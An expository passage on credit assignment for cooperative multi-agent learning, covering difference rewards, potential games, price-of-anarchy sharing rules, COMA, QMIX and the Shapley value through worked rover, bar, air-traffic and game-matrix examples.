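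With absence as the default, a rover is rewarded only for the points it is nearest to, and only for its improvement over the next-nearest rover. Suppose a point is worth 100, one rover is 5 units away and the next is 10 away. The nearer rover receives 100/25 − 100/100 = 3. If the second rover also moves to a distance of 5, G does not increase, and both rovers receive zero for that point. By the same arithmetic, two agents that cause the same harm can each receive no penalty. A local score that ignores the other rovers would give each of them 4, so both would crowd around the most valuable points.

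With ten rovers and fixed points, rovers with the difference reward did best by a wide margin. Those with the local score improved quickly and then levelled off, while those with the team reward learned slowly but eventually overtook them. The difference reward also did best with thirty rovers and thirty points in new random positions every episode, so the rovers had not simply memorised a route. Agogino and Tumer reported gains of up to 600% over the team reward.

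Computing the second value of G takes almost no computation in the bar and rover problems, but it takes more for air traffic. In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, Tumer and Agogino (2007) used FACET, a NASA simulator of US airspace, with 300 aircraft heading for two congested areas. Each of 20 agents controlled one fix, a point on the map that flight plans pass through, and chose how many miles apart approaching aircraft had to fly. Wider spacing relieves crowding further along the route but delays the aircraft behind. G was minus the average of a delay penalty and a congestion penalty, so values nearer zero are better.

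To find out what would have happened without one agent, Tumer and Agogino had to run the simulator again. Twenty agents therefore need 21 runs per learning episode, while the team reward needs one. Their results, averaged over thirty trials, separate the quality of the reward from the cost of computing it:

| Method | Simulator runs | Learning episodes | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |
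| Difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Team reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Best of many random policies | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

The difference reward cut the penalty by nearly half compared with the team reward over the same number of episodes, and by a third with the same amount of computing, even though its agents then had only 100 episodes to learn from. Rough estimates of the second value needed no extra simulator runs and scored about −233, which was better than the exact difference reward with the same amount of computing.

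In *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino also let the agents hold flights on the ground and reroute them, and reported up to 80% less congestion than with the team reward. All these results come from simulation, where the designer can rerun the same day of traffic with one agent removed, which isn't possible at a real airport.

### What the designer has to know

The team reward requires only the value of G, but a difference reward also requires computing G for a joint action that never happened, usually with a formula or a simulator. For example, if a customer's rating is the only measure of a team's work, nobody can look up what the rating would have been without one of the team members.

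The agents may also need information about one another. A rover can work out its reward from the points it sees and the distance from each point to the next-nearest rover. In the sensor problem, every active sensor affects the average, so an agent needs a summary of the whole system. HolmesParker and colleagues divided the 10,000 sensors into teams of 25 to 200, each with a controller that switched the whole team on or off. The sensors learned first, within their teams, and then the controllers learned. This cut the information each agent had to handle by about 99%. Combining teams with difference rewards also made the final error orders of magnitude lower than with either method alone.

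If actions have lasting consequences, the designer also has to know which later events the agent affected. Suppose other agents copy what a leader does. If the second term replaces the leader's action but keeps the copies, that term still depends on what the leader did, and the proof that the reward is factored no longer applies.

### Systems that evolve over time

Tumer and Agogino work through a small case with two rovers that each make two moves. A token worth 10 is one step to the left of the second rover and two steps to the right of the first. Another token, worth 5, is to the second rover's right. Whichever rover reaches a token first removes it.

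Suppose the first rover moves right twice and the second moves left and takes the 10. If each rover is rewarded for the tokens it collects, the second has no reason to change, because going right would earn it only 5. The group ends up with 10 out of a possible 15.

With absence as the default, the second rover receives +10 on the first step, when it picks up the token. On the second step it receives −10, because the first rover would have reached the token then if the second had been absent. Its total is zero, whereas going right would give it 5, so it learns to go right and the group collects 15. Without the −10, which may look like a punishment for doing nothing, the total would overstate what the rover added.

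In larger versions, 40 rovers searched a 20 × 20 grid and 100 rovers searched a 32 × 32 grid. When most of the value lay in one corner, rovers rewarded only for their own tokens did worse than rovers moving at random, because they all headed for that corner. Rovers given the team reward did slightly better than those given the selfish one. The difference reward that compares the result with the rover's absence worked very well, and the one that compares it with an average action came close to the optimum.

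The aristocrat utility did no better than absence here, although it is the most learnable in theory. The designer would have to average G over every possible sequence of moves, and with four moves per step, ten steps allow 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. Tumer and Agogino instead averaged over only the four moves available at the latest step and treated them as equally likely, which lost much of the theoretical advantage.

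In the token calculation, the other rovers keep their actual paths when one rover is removed, so nobody has to simulate what they would have done. Wolpert and Tumer generalise this idea with the effect set, which contains every part of the system's history that the agent's initial choice can change. To compute the reward's second term, the designer replaces the entire effect set with fixed values and evaluates G on the result. By definition, the agent's choice cannot affect this term, so the reward is factored. The altered history may be physically impossible, and the reward may then be a poor measure of the agent's actual contribution.

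If the designer leaves something the agent affects out of the effect set, the reward may no longer be factored. Including too much keeps the reward factored, but less of the noise cancels. If the set contains the whole system, the second term is a constant and the agent is back to learning from the team reward.

At the bar, an agent's pick can influence what others learn and so what they pick in later weeks. Wolpert and colleagues ignored this and treated only the agent's own picks as its effect set. Their agents still reached the optimum, so the approximation was good enough there. It would be much riskier for language models that work in turn, each reading what the previous one wrote.

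The alternative is to rerun everything that follows the changed action, as in the air traffic study. Wolpert and Lawson found a way to get the same answer without a rerun when the system follows a linear rule. In such a system, the final state is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's starting value. If the final state is (3.0, 1.7) and one agent contributed (0.5, 0.2), subtracting gives (2.5, 1.5) as the state without that agent. To calculate the agent's contribution, the designer needs to know its part of the rule and its starting value.

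A quadratic rule also contains products of two agents' starting values, so the designer has to subtract every product that involves the agent being rewarded. For more general rules, Wolpert and Lawson use the rule's slope to estimate the effect of a small change in that agent's starting value. This estimate is approximate and requires a rule that changes smoothly.

Wolpert and Lawson tried this last method with 50 agents that could each move a number up, move it down or leave it alone. Under the team reward, the agents chose no better than at random. The difference reward led to better choices and a higher G. When they changed the rule so that more directions led downhill, G fell over time under the team reward but kept rising under the difference reward.

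## Which joint outcomes the rewards lead to

When one agent switches actions, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as G, but reaching a better joint outcome sometimes requires two agents to switch at once. Suppose a* is the joint action with the highest G, so no single switch from a* can raise G. If the rewards are factored, meaning that an agent's reward rises exactly when its own switch raises G, then no agent gains by leaving a*, and a* is a Nash equilibrium. For the same reason, every other joint action that no single switch can improve is also an equilibrium, and some of these may have a far lower G.

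The sixty-agent bar has no such trap. Under difference rewards, attendance is stable only in the best arrangement. Many other problems do have one.

### How agents with the same goal miscoordinate

In the climbing game, a standard test that *QSIM* (2026) uses to compare learning algorithms, two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive G:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
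| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best outcome is 11, with agent 1 at C and agent 2 at A. If both are at B, they receive 7. Switching alone from there would give agent 1 either 6 or −30 and agent 2 either −30 or 0, so neither switches.

Ordinary learning tends to lead the agents to the outcome worth 7. While agent 2 still picks at random, agent 1 averages 3.7 from A, −7.7 from B and −6.3 from C, so it comes to prefer A. Agent 2 comes to prefer C for the same reason, and the pair receives 5. With agent 1 at A, agent 2 does better by switching to B, which gives 6. Agent 1 then does better by switching to B too, which gives 7, and neither agent can raise the reward further by switching alone. Both agents have the same reward throughout, and difference rewards would lead them along the same path.

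*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a milder case, in which two agents choose between actions labelled "query" and "local". Each receives 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both stay local. If only one queries, it receives −0.10 and the other receives 0.50. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. But an agent does better by querying only if its partner queries with a probability above 0.9, because querying alone loses it 0.45 relative to staying local, while staying local when its partner queries loses it only 0.05.

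If G is the sum of the two payoffs, these private payoffs are factored, meaning that an agent's switch raises its own payoff if and only if it raises the sum. If the designer instead gives each agent the sum, both equilibria remain, but the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so agents that are unsure of each other are much more likely to query. Factoredness depends only on the sign of a change in reward, while the agents' choice between two equilibria can depend on the size of the change.

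### Potential games

When a single function tracks every agent's incentive to switch, a game is called a potential game. In an exact potential game, there is a function Φ of the joint action such that, for every agent i and every switch from aᵢ to aᵢ′,

rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

In an ordinal potential game, when one agent changes its action, the resulting changes in its reward and in the potential need only have the same sign. G is therefore an ordinal potential if every agent's reward is factored. For difference rewards, G is an exact potential, as Garrido-Merchán shows in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026).

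If a game has a potential Φ and finitely many joint actions, agents who switch actions one at a time to improve their own rewards will eventually stop. Each switch raises Φ, so the agents never return to an earlier joint action and must run out of improving switches. They are then at an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) also gives this result for ordinal potentials.

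The potential need not be G. In a congestion game, an agent's reward from a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every such game has a potential, and Hoefer's *Pure Nash Equilibria* calculates it by summing, over all resources, the rewards a user would get with one user present, with two, and so on up to the actual number. At the bar, under equal shares, a night with y visitors adds exp(−1/3) + exp(−2/3) + … + exp(−y/3) to the potential Φ. The agents were steadily increasing Φ rather than G. Φ is 16.66 in the even arrangement and only 12.11 in the best one, although G is nearly twice as high in the best one.

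The simplest rule that reaches an equilibrium is best response, in which agents take turns picking their best action against the others' current choices. It stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. Log-linear learning can leave a poor equilibrium. One agent at a time reconsiders, picking each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward/T), where T is a temperature. In an exact potential game, the long-run frequency of each joint action is proportional to exp(Φ/T), where Φ is its potential, so the joint actions with the highest potential occur most often. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) notes that many distributed learning rules converge to these joint actions.

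With difference rewards, log-linear learning favours the joint actions with the highest G. With the private payoffs in the query example, the exact potential is 0.40 higher when both agents stay local than at the better equilibrium, so log-linear learning favours the worse equilibrium even though the payoffs are factored.

The agents can also take a long time to reach the better outcome. In the climbing game at T = 1, the outcome worth 11 eventually occurs about 55 times as often as the one worth 7. But to get from 7 to 11, the agents have to pass through a joint action worth 0. The chance of doing so falls roughly as exp(−7/T), which is about 1 in 1,100 at T = 1 and 1 in 1.2 million at T = 0.5.

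### The worst equilibrium and the best one

If the designer can't be sure which equilibrium the agents will reach, it makes sense to ask how bad it could be. The price of anarchy is G at the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable G, taking the lowest such ratio over a class of problems. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium in each problem instead. Both lie between 0 and 1 when G is never negative, and higher is better. Some researchers, including Garrido-Merchán, invert the ratio, so their values are at least 1 and lower is better.

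An example with three targets shows how a reward affects these ratios. Target A is worth 1, B is worth 0.99 and C is worth 0.01, and each counts once no matter how many agents choose it. Agent 1 may choose A or B, and agent 2 may choose A or C. Under marginal contribution, which is the difference reward with absence as the default, an agent receives its target's full value if no other agent chooses that target, and nothing otherwise. Under half-shares, two agents that choose the same target each receive half its value.

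| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | G | Marginal contribution (agent 1, agent 2) | Half-shares (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.00 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A | C | 1.01 | 1, 0.01 | 1, 0.01 |
| B | A | 1.99 | 0.99, 1 | 0.99, 1 |
| B | C | 1.00 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 |

Under marginal contribution, agent 1 can settle at A and agent 2 at C. Agent 1's reward would drop from 1 to 0.99 if it moved to B, and agent 2's would drop from 0.01 to 0 if it joined agent 1 at A. At this equilibrium, G is 1.01 and the maximum is 1.99, a ratio of 0.51. The team reward has the same equilibria.

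With half-shares, the bad outcome is no longer stable. Agent 2 now gains by moving to A, since half of 1 is more than 0.01. That leaves agent 1 with 0.5, so it moves to B for 0.99, and then neither agent gains by moving again. Half-shares work here because they aren't factored. A factored reward would have discouraged agent 2's move, which lowers G from 1.01 to 1.00.

The same feature of half-shares can lower G in other cases. Suppose A is still worth 1, but each agent has its own alternative worth 0.4. Under half-shares, each agent prefers 0.5 at A to 0.4 alone, so both stay at A and G is 1.0. Under marginal contribution, an agent that shares A receives nothing, so one agent leaves and G is 1.4.

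### Computing the best sharing rule

In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) developed a method for finding the sharing rule with the best worst case. In their model, each resource r has a value v_r. If j agents choose it, it adds v_r·w(j) to G, and each of those agents receives v_r·f(j). An agent may choose several resources at once and receives the sum of the rewards. The designer knows the function w and the largest possible number of agents, n, but must fix the rule f before learning which resources exist, what they are worth or which agents can choose them.

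In a covering problem, each target counts once, as in the example, so w(j) = 1 for every j ≥ 1. In the vehicle-target problem, each vehicle succeeds against its target with probability p, so w(j) = 1 − (1 − p)ʲ. When j vehicles are at a target, marginal contribution gives each of them p(1 − p)ʲ⁻¹, the amount the j-th vehicle adds. This reward guarantees at least half of the best achievable G, whatever the targets are worth and whichever ones each vehicle can reach.

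A better rule comes from a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Its n + 1 unknowns are the values f(1), …, f(n) and a number μ. The program makes μ as small as possible, subject to

w(b + x) − μ·w(a + x) + a·f(a + x) − b·f(a + x + 1) ≤ 0

for all whole numbers a, x and b that add up to between 1 and n, with w(0) = 0. The guaranteed ratio is 1/μ. The reason is short:

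1. Compare any equilibrium with the best joint action. At a given resource, let a be the number of agents that choose it only in the equilibrium, b the number that choose it only in the best joint action, and x the number that choose it in both.
2. At the equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone to its part of the best joint action. By switching, each of the a agents would give up f(a + x), and each of the b agents would receive f(a + x + 1). Adding this up over all agents and resources, the sum of v_r·[a·f(a + x) − b·f(a + x + 1)] is at least zero.
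3. Multiply the program's constraint for each resource by v_r and add up the results. The terms in f have a sum of at least zero, so the best G can be at most μ times G at the equilibrium.

Paccagnan and colleagues also prove that the ratio is exact, meaning that some problem in the class reaches it. They reduce the number of constraints to 2n² + 1 for n agents, so ten agents need 11 unknowns and 201 constraints.

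Suppose there are two agents and each target counts once. An agent alone at a target receives its full value, and two agents at the same target each receive a fraction s of it. The program's binding constraints are then μ ≥ 2 − s and μ ≥ 1 + s. The smallest μ that satisfies both is 3/2, at s = 1/2, so half-shares guarantee two thirds of the best G, more than any other fraction does.

In the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) report that an optimised reward rule guarantees a ratio of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, for covering problems with any number of agents. Equal shares guarantee only 1/2. When two agents are at the same target, the optimised rule gives each about 0.418 of the target's value, so together they receive less than it is worth. No fast centralised algorithm can guarantee a ratio above 1 − 1/e unless P = NP, meaning that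 every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

They also generated 100,000 random vehicle-target problems with p = 0.8, each with ten vehicles, eleven targets and two options per vehicle, and searched each one exhaustively for its worst equilibrium.

| Rule | Guaranteed ratio | Lowest ratio in the random problems |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
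| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimised rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The optimised rule kept its lead, but results on the random problems were all well above the guaranteed minimum. In a larger test, 100 network nodes each chose up to five of 1,000 data items to store, aiming to meet as many requests as possible. The optimised rule again beat equal shares, on average and in the worst cases.

Sharing rules help much less when agents are worth more together than apart. Suppose w(j) = j² and each of twenty agents can choose either its own site, worth 1, or a common site, also worth 1. If they all choose their own sites, G is 20. If they all chose the common site, G would be 400, but the first agent to move there would be alone and gain nothing. Paccagnan and Marden prove that equal shares give the best guarantee for problems of this type, n/w(n) of the best possible G, or 5% here. A sharing rule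 can't do better because a lone agent receives f(1) at either site, regardless of the rewards set for larger groups.

### The price of a better worst case

The two examples with target A suggest that a designer can't protect against bad equilibria for free. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, prove this for covering problems in which each agent chooses one target and its reward depends only on the target's value and the number of agents there. If at most two agents can reach any one target, the guarantees for a shared fraction s between 0 and 1 are

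price of anarchy = 1 / (1 + max(s, 1 − s))

price of stability = 1 / (1 + s)

| Fraction of the value each of two agents receives | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (marginal contribution) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 (half-share) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

As more agents can reach the same target, the best possible price of anarchy falls towards 0.632, and the price of stability under the sharing rule that achieves it falls too. Marginal contribution is the only rule that always keeps the best joint action as an equilibrium. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on the learning algorithm. A designer should use marginal contribution if the agents can reliably find the best equilibrium, but has a reason to use the sharing rule if they stop at the first equilibrium they reach.

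Giving each agent a little more information removes the trade-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare two numbers: the value of the best target on its own list that nobody else has taken, and the value of the best free target that it or the agents linked to it could reach. If the first is at least as large, the agent receives its marginal contribution. Otherwise it receives the optimised share. When the agents in the first example are at A and C, agent 2 has nothing better than 0.01 available, but agent 1 could reach B for 0.99. Agent 2 therefore receives a share of A if it moves there, and agent 1 then moves to B. When each alternative is worth 0.4, both agents receive their marginal contribution and one of them leaves A. This rule achieves the best possible price of anarchy and a price of stability of 1. Giving every agent G guarantees only half of the optimal value, even though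 G depends on the whole system.

Agents can also escape a poor outcome by switching actions together. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that all maximise G and can change their actions in groups of up to k. Switching in pairs is enough to escape A and C in the target example, and the outcome worth 7 in the climbing game. Larger groups never make the guarantee worse, and a group of all n agents finds the best joint action. But the checking required grows exponentially with k. With 20 agents and seven options each, there are 1,140 groups of three, and each has 343 joint choices to compare.

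### Formulas for many problems, and agents that see only some others

The linear program must be solved separately for each function w. In *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021) give formulas that cover every w where each extra agent adds no more than the one before. The curvature c measures how much these additions shrink, and equals 1 minus the last agent's addition divided by the first agent's. They write w as a weighted sum of simple functions that rise at a constant rate up to k agents and more slowly beyond that. Each simple function has a known best sharing rule, and adding up those rules with the same weights gives a rule for w. This rule guarantees 1 − c/e, which is 0.632 if the last agent adds nothing and 0.816 if it adds half as much as the first.

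A guarantee covers only the worst case, but their simulations also measured typical results. They ran best response on 1,000 random vehicle-target problems at each of the success probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, again with ten vehicles and eleven targets. Of the three rewards they compared, the team reward had a lower minimum than equal shares and the new rule, but the highest median and 25th percentile. With every reward, at least a quarter of the runs ended at the best joint action. A designer who cares about typical results may therefore do better using G itself as the reward, at least if the agents can work out their best responses exactly. The vehicles in these simulations could, so the results don't reflect the noise that makes the team reward hard to learn from.

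All these rules require that an agent's reward can reflect everyone at its resource. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) extends the linear program to agents whose rewards count only the teammates they can observe. In covering problems, if even one agent can't observe one of its teammates, the best guarantee drops from 0.632 to at most 1/2, however large the team. Marginal contribution guarantees 1/2 as long as at least one agent in every pair can observe the other.

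Blind agents, which observe nobody but may be observed, lower the guarantee further. If four of fifteen agents are blind and the rest can observe everyone, no rule guarantees more than a fifth of the best G, and marginal contribution achieves that. When agents are worth more together, limited observation doesn't lower the guarantee, because a reward that ignores the other agents already achieves the best guarantee of n/w(n). For problems between these cases, Singh and Brown found numerically that the rule designed for full observation stayed close to the best possible after some agents went blind. In some networks, though, a sharing rule may leave the agents with no equilibrium in fixed actions, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

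### From equilibria to learned behaviour

Each agent in the target problems makes one choice, but most learning agents make long sequences of choices. A Markov potential game is the multi-step version of a potential game. When one agent changes its policy, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's expected total reward. Tasks with a team reward are one example. In policy gradient methods, an agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that agents that do this independently in these games reach a Nash equilibrium, even when they estimate the direction from a finite number of samples.

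Convergence may take a long time. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) notes that plain policy gradient can be very slow, and proves that a variant with rescaled steps also converges. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) bounds the time to reach a point where no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy. With exact gradients, the number of steps grows as 1/ε². With samples and an approximate model of the rewards, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε takes 32 times as many samples.

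None of these results guarantees a good equilibrium. The 2021 proof for policy gradient leaves open the price of anarchy in Markov potential games, so the figure of 0.632 may not hold for multi-step tasks. The sharing rules also require G to be a sum over resources, with each term depending only on how many agents use that resource. They therefore don't cover a team of specialists, in which it matters who does which job.

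Reaching an equilibrium can be hard even in the one-step problems. Paccagnan and colleagues note that computing one is intractable in general for congestion games, although it is quick in some cases, such as when each agent picks a single resource from a list. In the data-storage test, the nodes needed at most 11 rounds of best response to reach one. Some guarantees don't require the agents to settle. Chandan and colleagues say their guarantee also covers coarse correlated equilibria, a looser kind of equilibrium that many simple learning algorithms approach on average over time. The agents still have to learn well enough that no fixed action would have earned them noticeably more.

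An optimised share can leave the group worse off if learning stops early. Under half-shares, for example, if learning ends just after agent 2 moves from C to A, both agents are at A and G is lower than before the move. Marginal contribution avoids this problem when agents improve one at a time, because it is factored, so each change that raises an agent's own reward also raises G.

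## Estimating an agent's contribution from data

A difference reward requires a formula or a simulator for G, but G is often a black box that only returns a score after the team has acted. In that case, the designer has to estimate each agent's contribution from records of what the team did and how it scored.

Records alone may not settle whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves this with roughly the following example. A hidden coin shows 0 or 1, the agent's action always matches it, and the recorded reward is always 1. One possibility is that action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 earns 1 only when the coin shows 0, which makes action 1 better by half a point on average. Another is that action 0 always earns 1 and action 1 earns 1 only when the coin shows 1, which makes action 1 worse by half a point on average. The records are the same in both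 cases. To rule out such errors, the designer needs records of everything that influenced both the choice and the result, and the agent must sometimes try each action in each situation. The designer can also avoid the problem by restoring a saved state and running both actions from it.

### A local model of G

Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, had each agent build its own model of G from its own state, its own action and the value of G, which the system broadcasts to everyone. After each step, the agent does the following:

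1. It moves its estimate Ĝᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ), for the state it was in and the action it took, towards the broadcast value of G.
2. It looks up its estimate for a default state and action, Ĝᵢ(default).
3. It learns from the reward D̂ᵢ = G − Ĝᵢ(default).

In their bar problem, the model is a list of ten numbers, one for each night. For rovers, it is a small neural network.

| Problem | Against the team reward | Against the exact difference reward |
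|---|---|---|
| Bar, 1,000 agents | Almost 10 times better | Nearly equal, but much slower to get there |
| 10 rovers | 23% better | 88% of its performance |
| 100 rovers | 49% better | 79% of its performance |

In the bar problem, the number an agent subtracts hardly depends on what its teammates did that week, so it can't cancel the noise they caused. The tenfold gain must come from something else. Perhaps the estimate tracks slow drifts in G, which the agent would otherwise credit to whichever night it had just tried.

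Colby and colleagues warn that an estimated reward is no longer guaranteed to be factored. They moved one rover at random in a million simulated states and checked whether the local model's value changed in the same direction as G. The directions matched in 94% of the states with ten rovers and in 78% with 100. Performance also fell, but two team sizes are too few to establish a relationship.

They also loaded policies from a five-rover simulation onto five wheeled robots, with ten people standing in for the points of interest. The robots observed nine of the ten people, and then all ten after the people moved, although one robot failed to find a safe path. The policies therefore worked outside the simulator, but the agents did all their learning, including estimating G, inside it.

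Sometimes the designer knows the formula for G, but an agent can't see the whole state. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer describe two ways to compute the agent's reward anyway. Suppose a rover is 5 units from a point worth 100, and a teammate it can't see may be equally close. The truncated difference utility treats everything unseen as absent, so the rover receives 100/25 = 4 even if the teammate is there and the rover adds nothing. The estimated difference utility averages over the possibilities, so the rover receives 2 if the teammate is there half the time. Neither reward is factored, but the estimated one is usually closer to being so.

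### A learned critic in place of G

A local model leaves out what the teammates did. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, included it by training one central critic for the whole team. Their method is known as COMA. The critic takes in the full state s and the joint action a, and predicts Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow. Agent i then learns from

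Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b)·Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

where b runs over the agent's actions and πᵢ(b) is the probability that it picks b. This is the aristocrat utility with the learned prediction Q in place of G. For example, suppose an agent picks A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, and the critic predicts 10 for A and 6 for B, given what the teammates did. The average is 9, so the agent receives +1 for A and −3 for B.

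COMA avoids the aristocrat utility's problem of going out of date as the policy changes, because its agents learn by policy gradient. Each agent adjusts its policy in the direction ∇log πᵢ(b), which makes action b more likely, in proportion to the credit for b. The subtracted term depends only on the state, the teammates' actions and the current policy, so for any one moment it is a fixed number h. Its average effect on the update is

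Σ_b πᵢ(b)·∇log πᵢ(b)·h = h·∇Σ_b πᵢ(b) = h·∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting h therefore reduces noise without changing the average update. On average, the agents learn the same thing as they would if each of them used the shared prediction Q as its reward.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only as far as that unit could shoot. All agents received the same reward, based mainly on damage inflicted and taken. The table gives average win rates in per cent, using the better version where a method had two.

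| Battle | Separate critics | Central critic, same credit for all | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

COMA's individual credit added between 4 and 10 points. Switching from separate critics to a central one added more in three of the four battles.

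The critic learns only from what followed the agent's chosen action. It has to estimate the effects of the other actions by generalising from other moments, and its errors there become errors in the credit. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) measured these errors in a simulated wildfire that eight agents fight with hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The simulator can replay any moment with a different action and the same random events. Four trained critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² of about 0.9, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Chance events in the fire can change the final score far more than any one action, so a critic can predict the score well and still badly misjudge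 an action's effect.

### Building the team's value from separate parts

Value decomposition also learns a prediction for the whole team, but builds it from one value Qᵢ per agent, which depends only on that agent's own observations and action. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare two versions. Value decomposition networks, or VDN, add the values up:

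Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

QMIX, their own method, combines them with a neural network whose weights can't be negative, so that

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Another network sets these weights according to the state, so an agent can matter more in some situations than in others. During training, the designer adjusts all the networks to bring Q_tot closer to the team reward plus the predicted value of what comes next. The designer doesn't compute a separate reward for any agent. After training, the designer discards the mixing network, and each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ.

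The constraint on the weights, called monotonicity, is analogous to factoredness for a reward. With the teammates' actions fixed, an action with a higher Qᵢ can't lead to a lower Q_tot. So when every agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ, the resulting joint action has the highest Q_tot. Twenty agents with seven actions each therefore compare 140 values in total instead of 7²⁰.

But Qᵢ is also perfectly learnable, because it ignores what the teammates are doing at that moment. As with rewards, it can be both factored and learnable only when an agent's best action doesn't depend on the others' simultaneous choices. VDN goes further and assumes that the true value is a sum. Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022) judge these methods by factoredness and learnability in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, and they consider VDN's assumption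 weak in complex games.

Rashid and colleagues tested VDN, which estimates the team's value as a sum of per-agent values, on a game where a sum can't fit the rewards. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team's reward is 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Switching from A to B adds 1 or 7 depending on what the other agent does, but in a sum it must always add the same amount. VDN estimated the value of the best outcome at 6.51 instead of 8. Agent 1 could choose beforehand between this game and one where the reward was always 7, and with VDN it chose the 7 because that was higher than the estimate. With QMIX, which learned the correct value of 8, it chose the better game.

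QMIX fails when an agent's ranking of its actions has to change with its partner's choice. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained QMIX on the game below. The values it learned are in brackets.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 12 (−12.0) | −12 (−12.0) | −12 (−12.0) |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 (−12.0) | 0 (0.0) | 0 (−0.1) |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 (−12.0) | 0 (0.0) | 0 (0.0) |

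A is the best choice if the partner picks A, and the worst otherwise. QMIX has to rank A either above or below B regardless of what the partner picks. It ranked A last, and the agents got a reward of 0. Agents that usually pick B or C rarely try A together, so the large error in the top left cell, where both pick A, has little effect on training.

Hu and colleagues then removed the constraint, and the unconstrained version learned all nine payoffs. They prove that if agents mostly take the actions they currently rate highest, learning moves away from any solution where the agents' individual best choices don't produce the best joint action. If the agents explore uniformly at random, learning can get stuck at such a solution. The proof covers a single situation with known payoffs. The unconstrained version also beat QMIX on StarCraft and simulated football, but in those tests it used a bonus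 for reaching new situations and a different training target, so dropping the constraint may not explain the whole gain.

### The Shapley value

A difference reward removes one agent from the full team, so agents that can stand in for one another may all receive nothing. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also takes every smaller team into account. Let v(S) be the value of G when only the agents in group S take part. The credit for agent i is

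φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all the groups that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the agents in S come before i.

Suppose that moving a fridge takes two agents and is worth 12. Agent 1 can carry a backpack at the same time, which is worth 6. A third agent at the fridge adds nothing.

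| Order of arrival | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The averages add up to 18, which is G for the full team. The difference rewards would be 6, 0 and 0.

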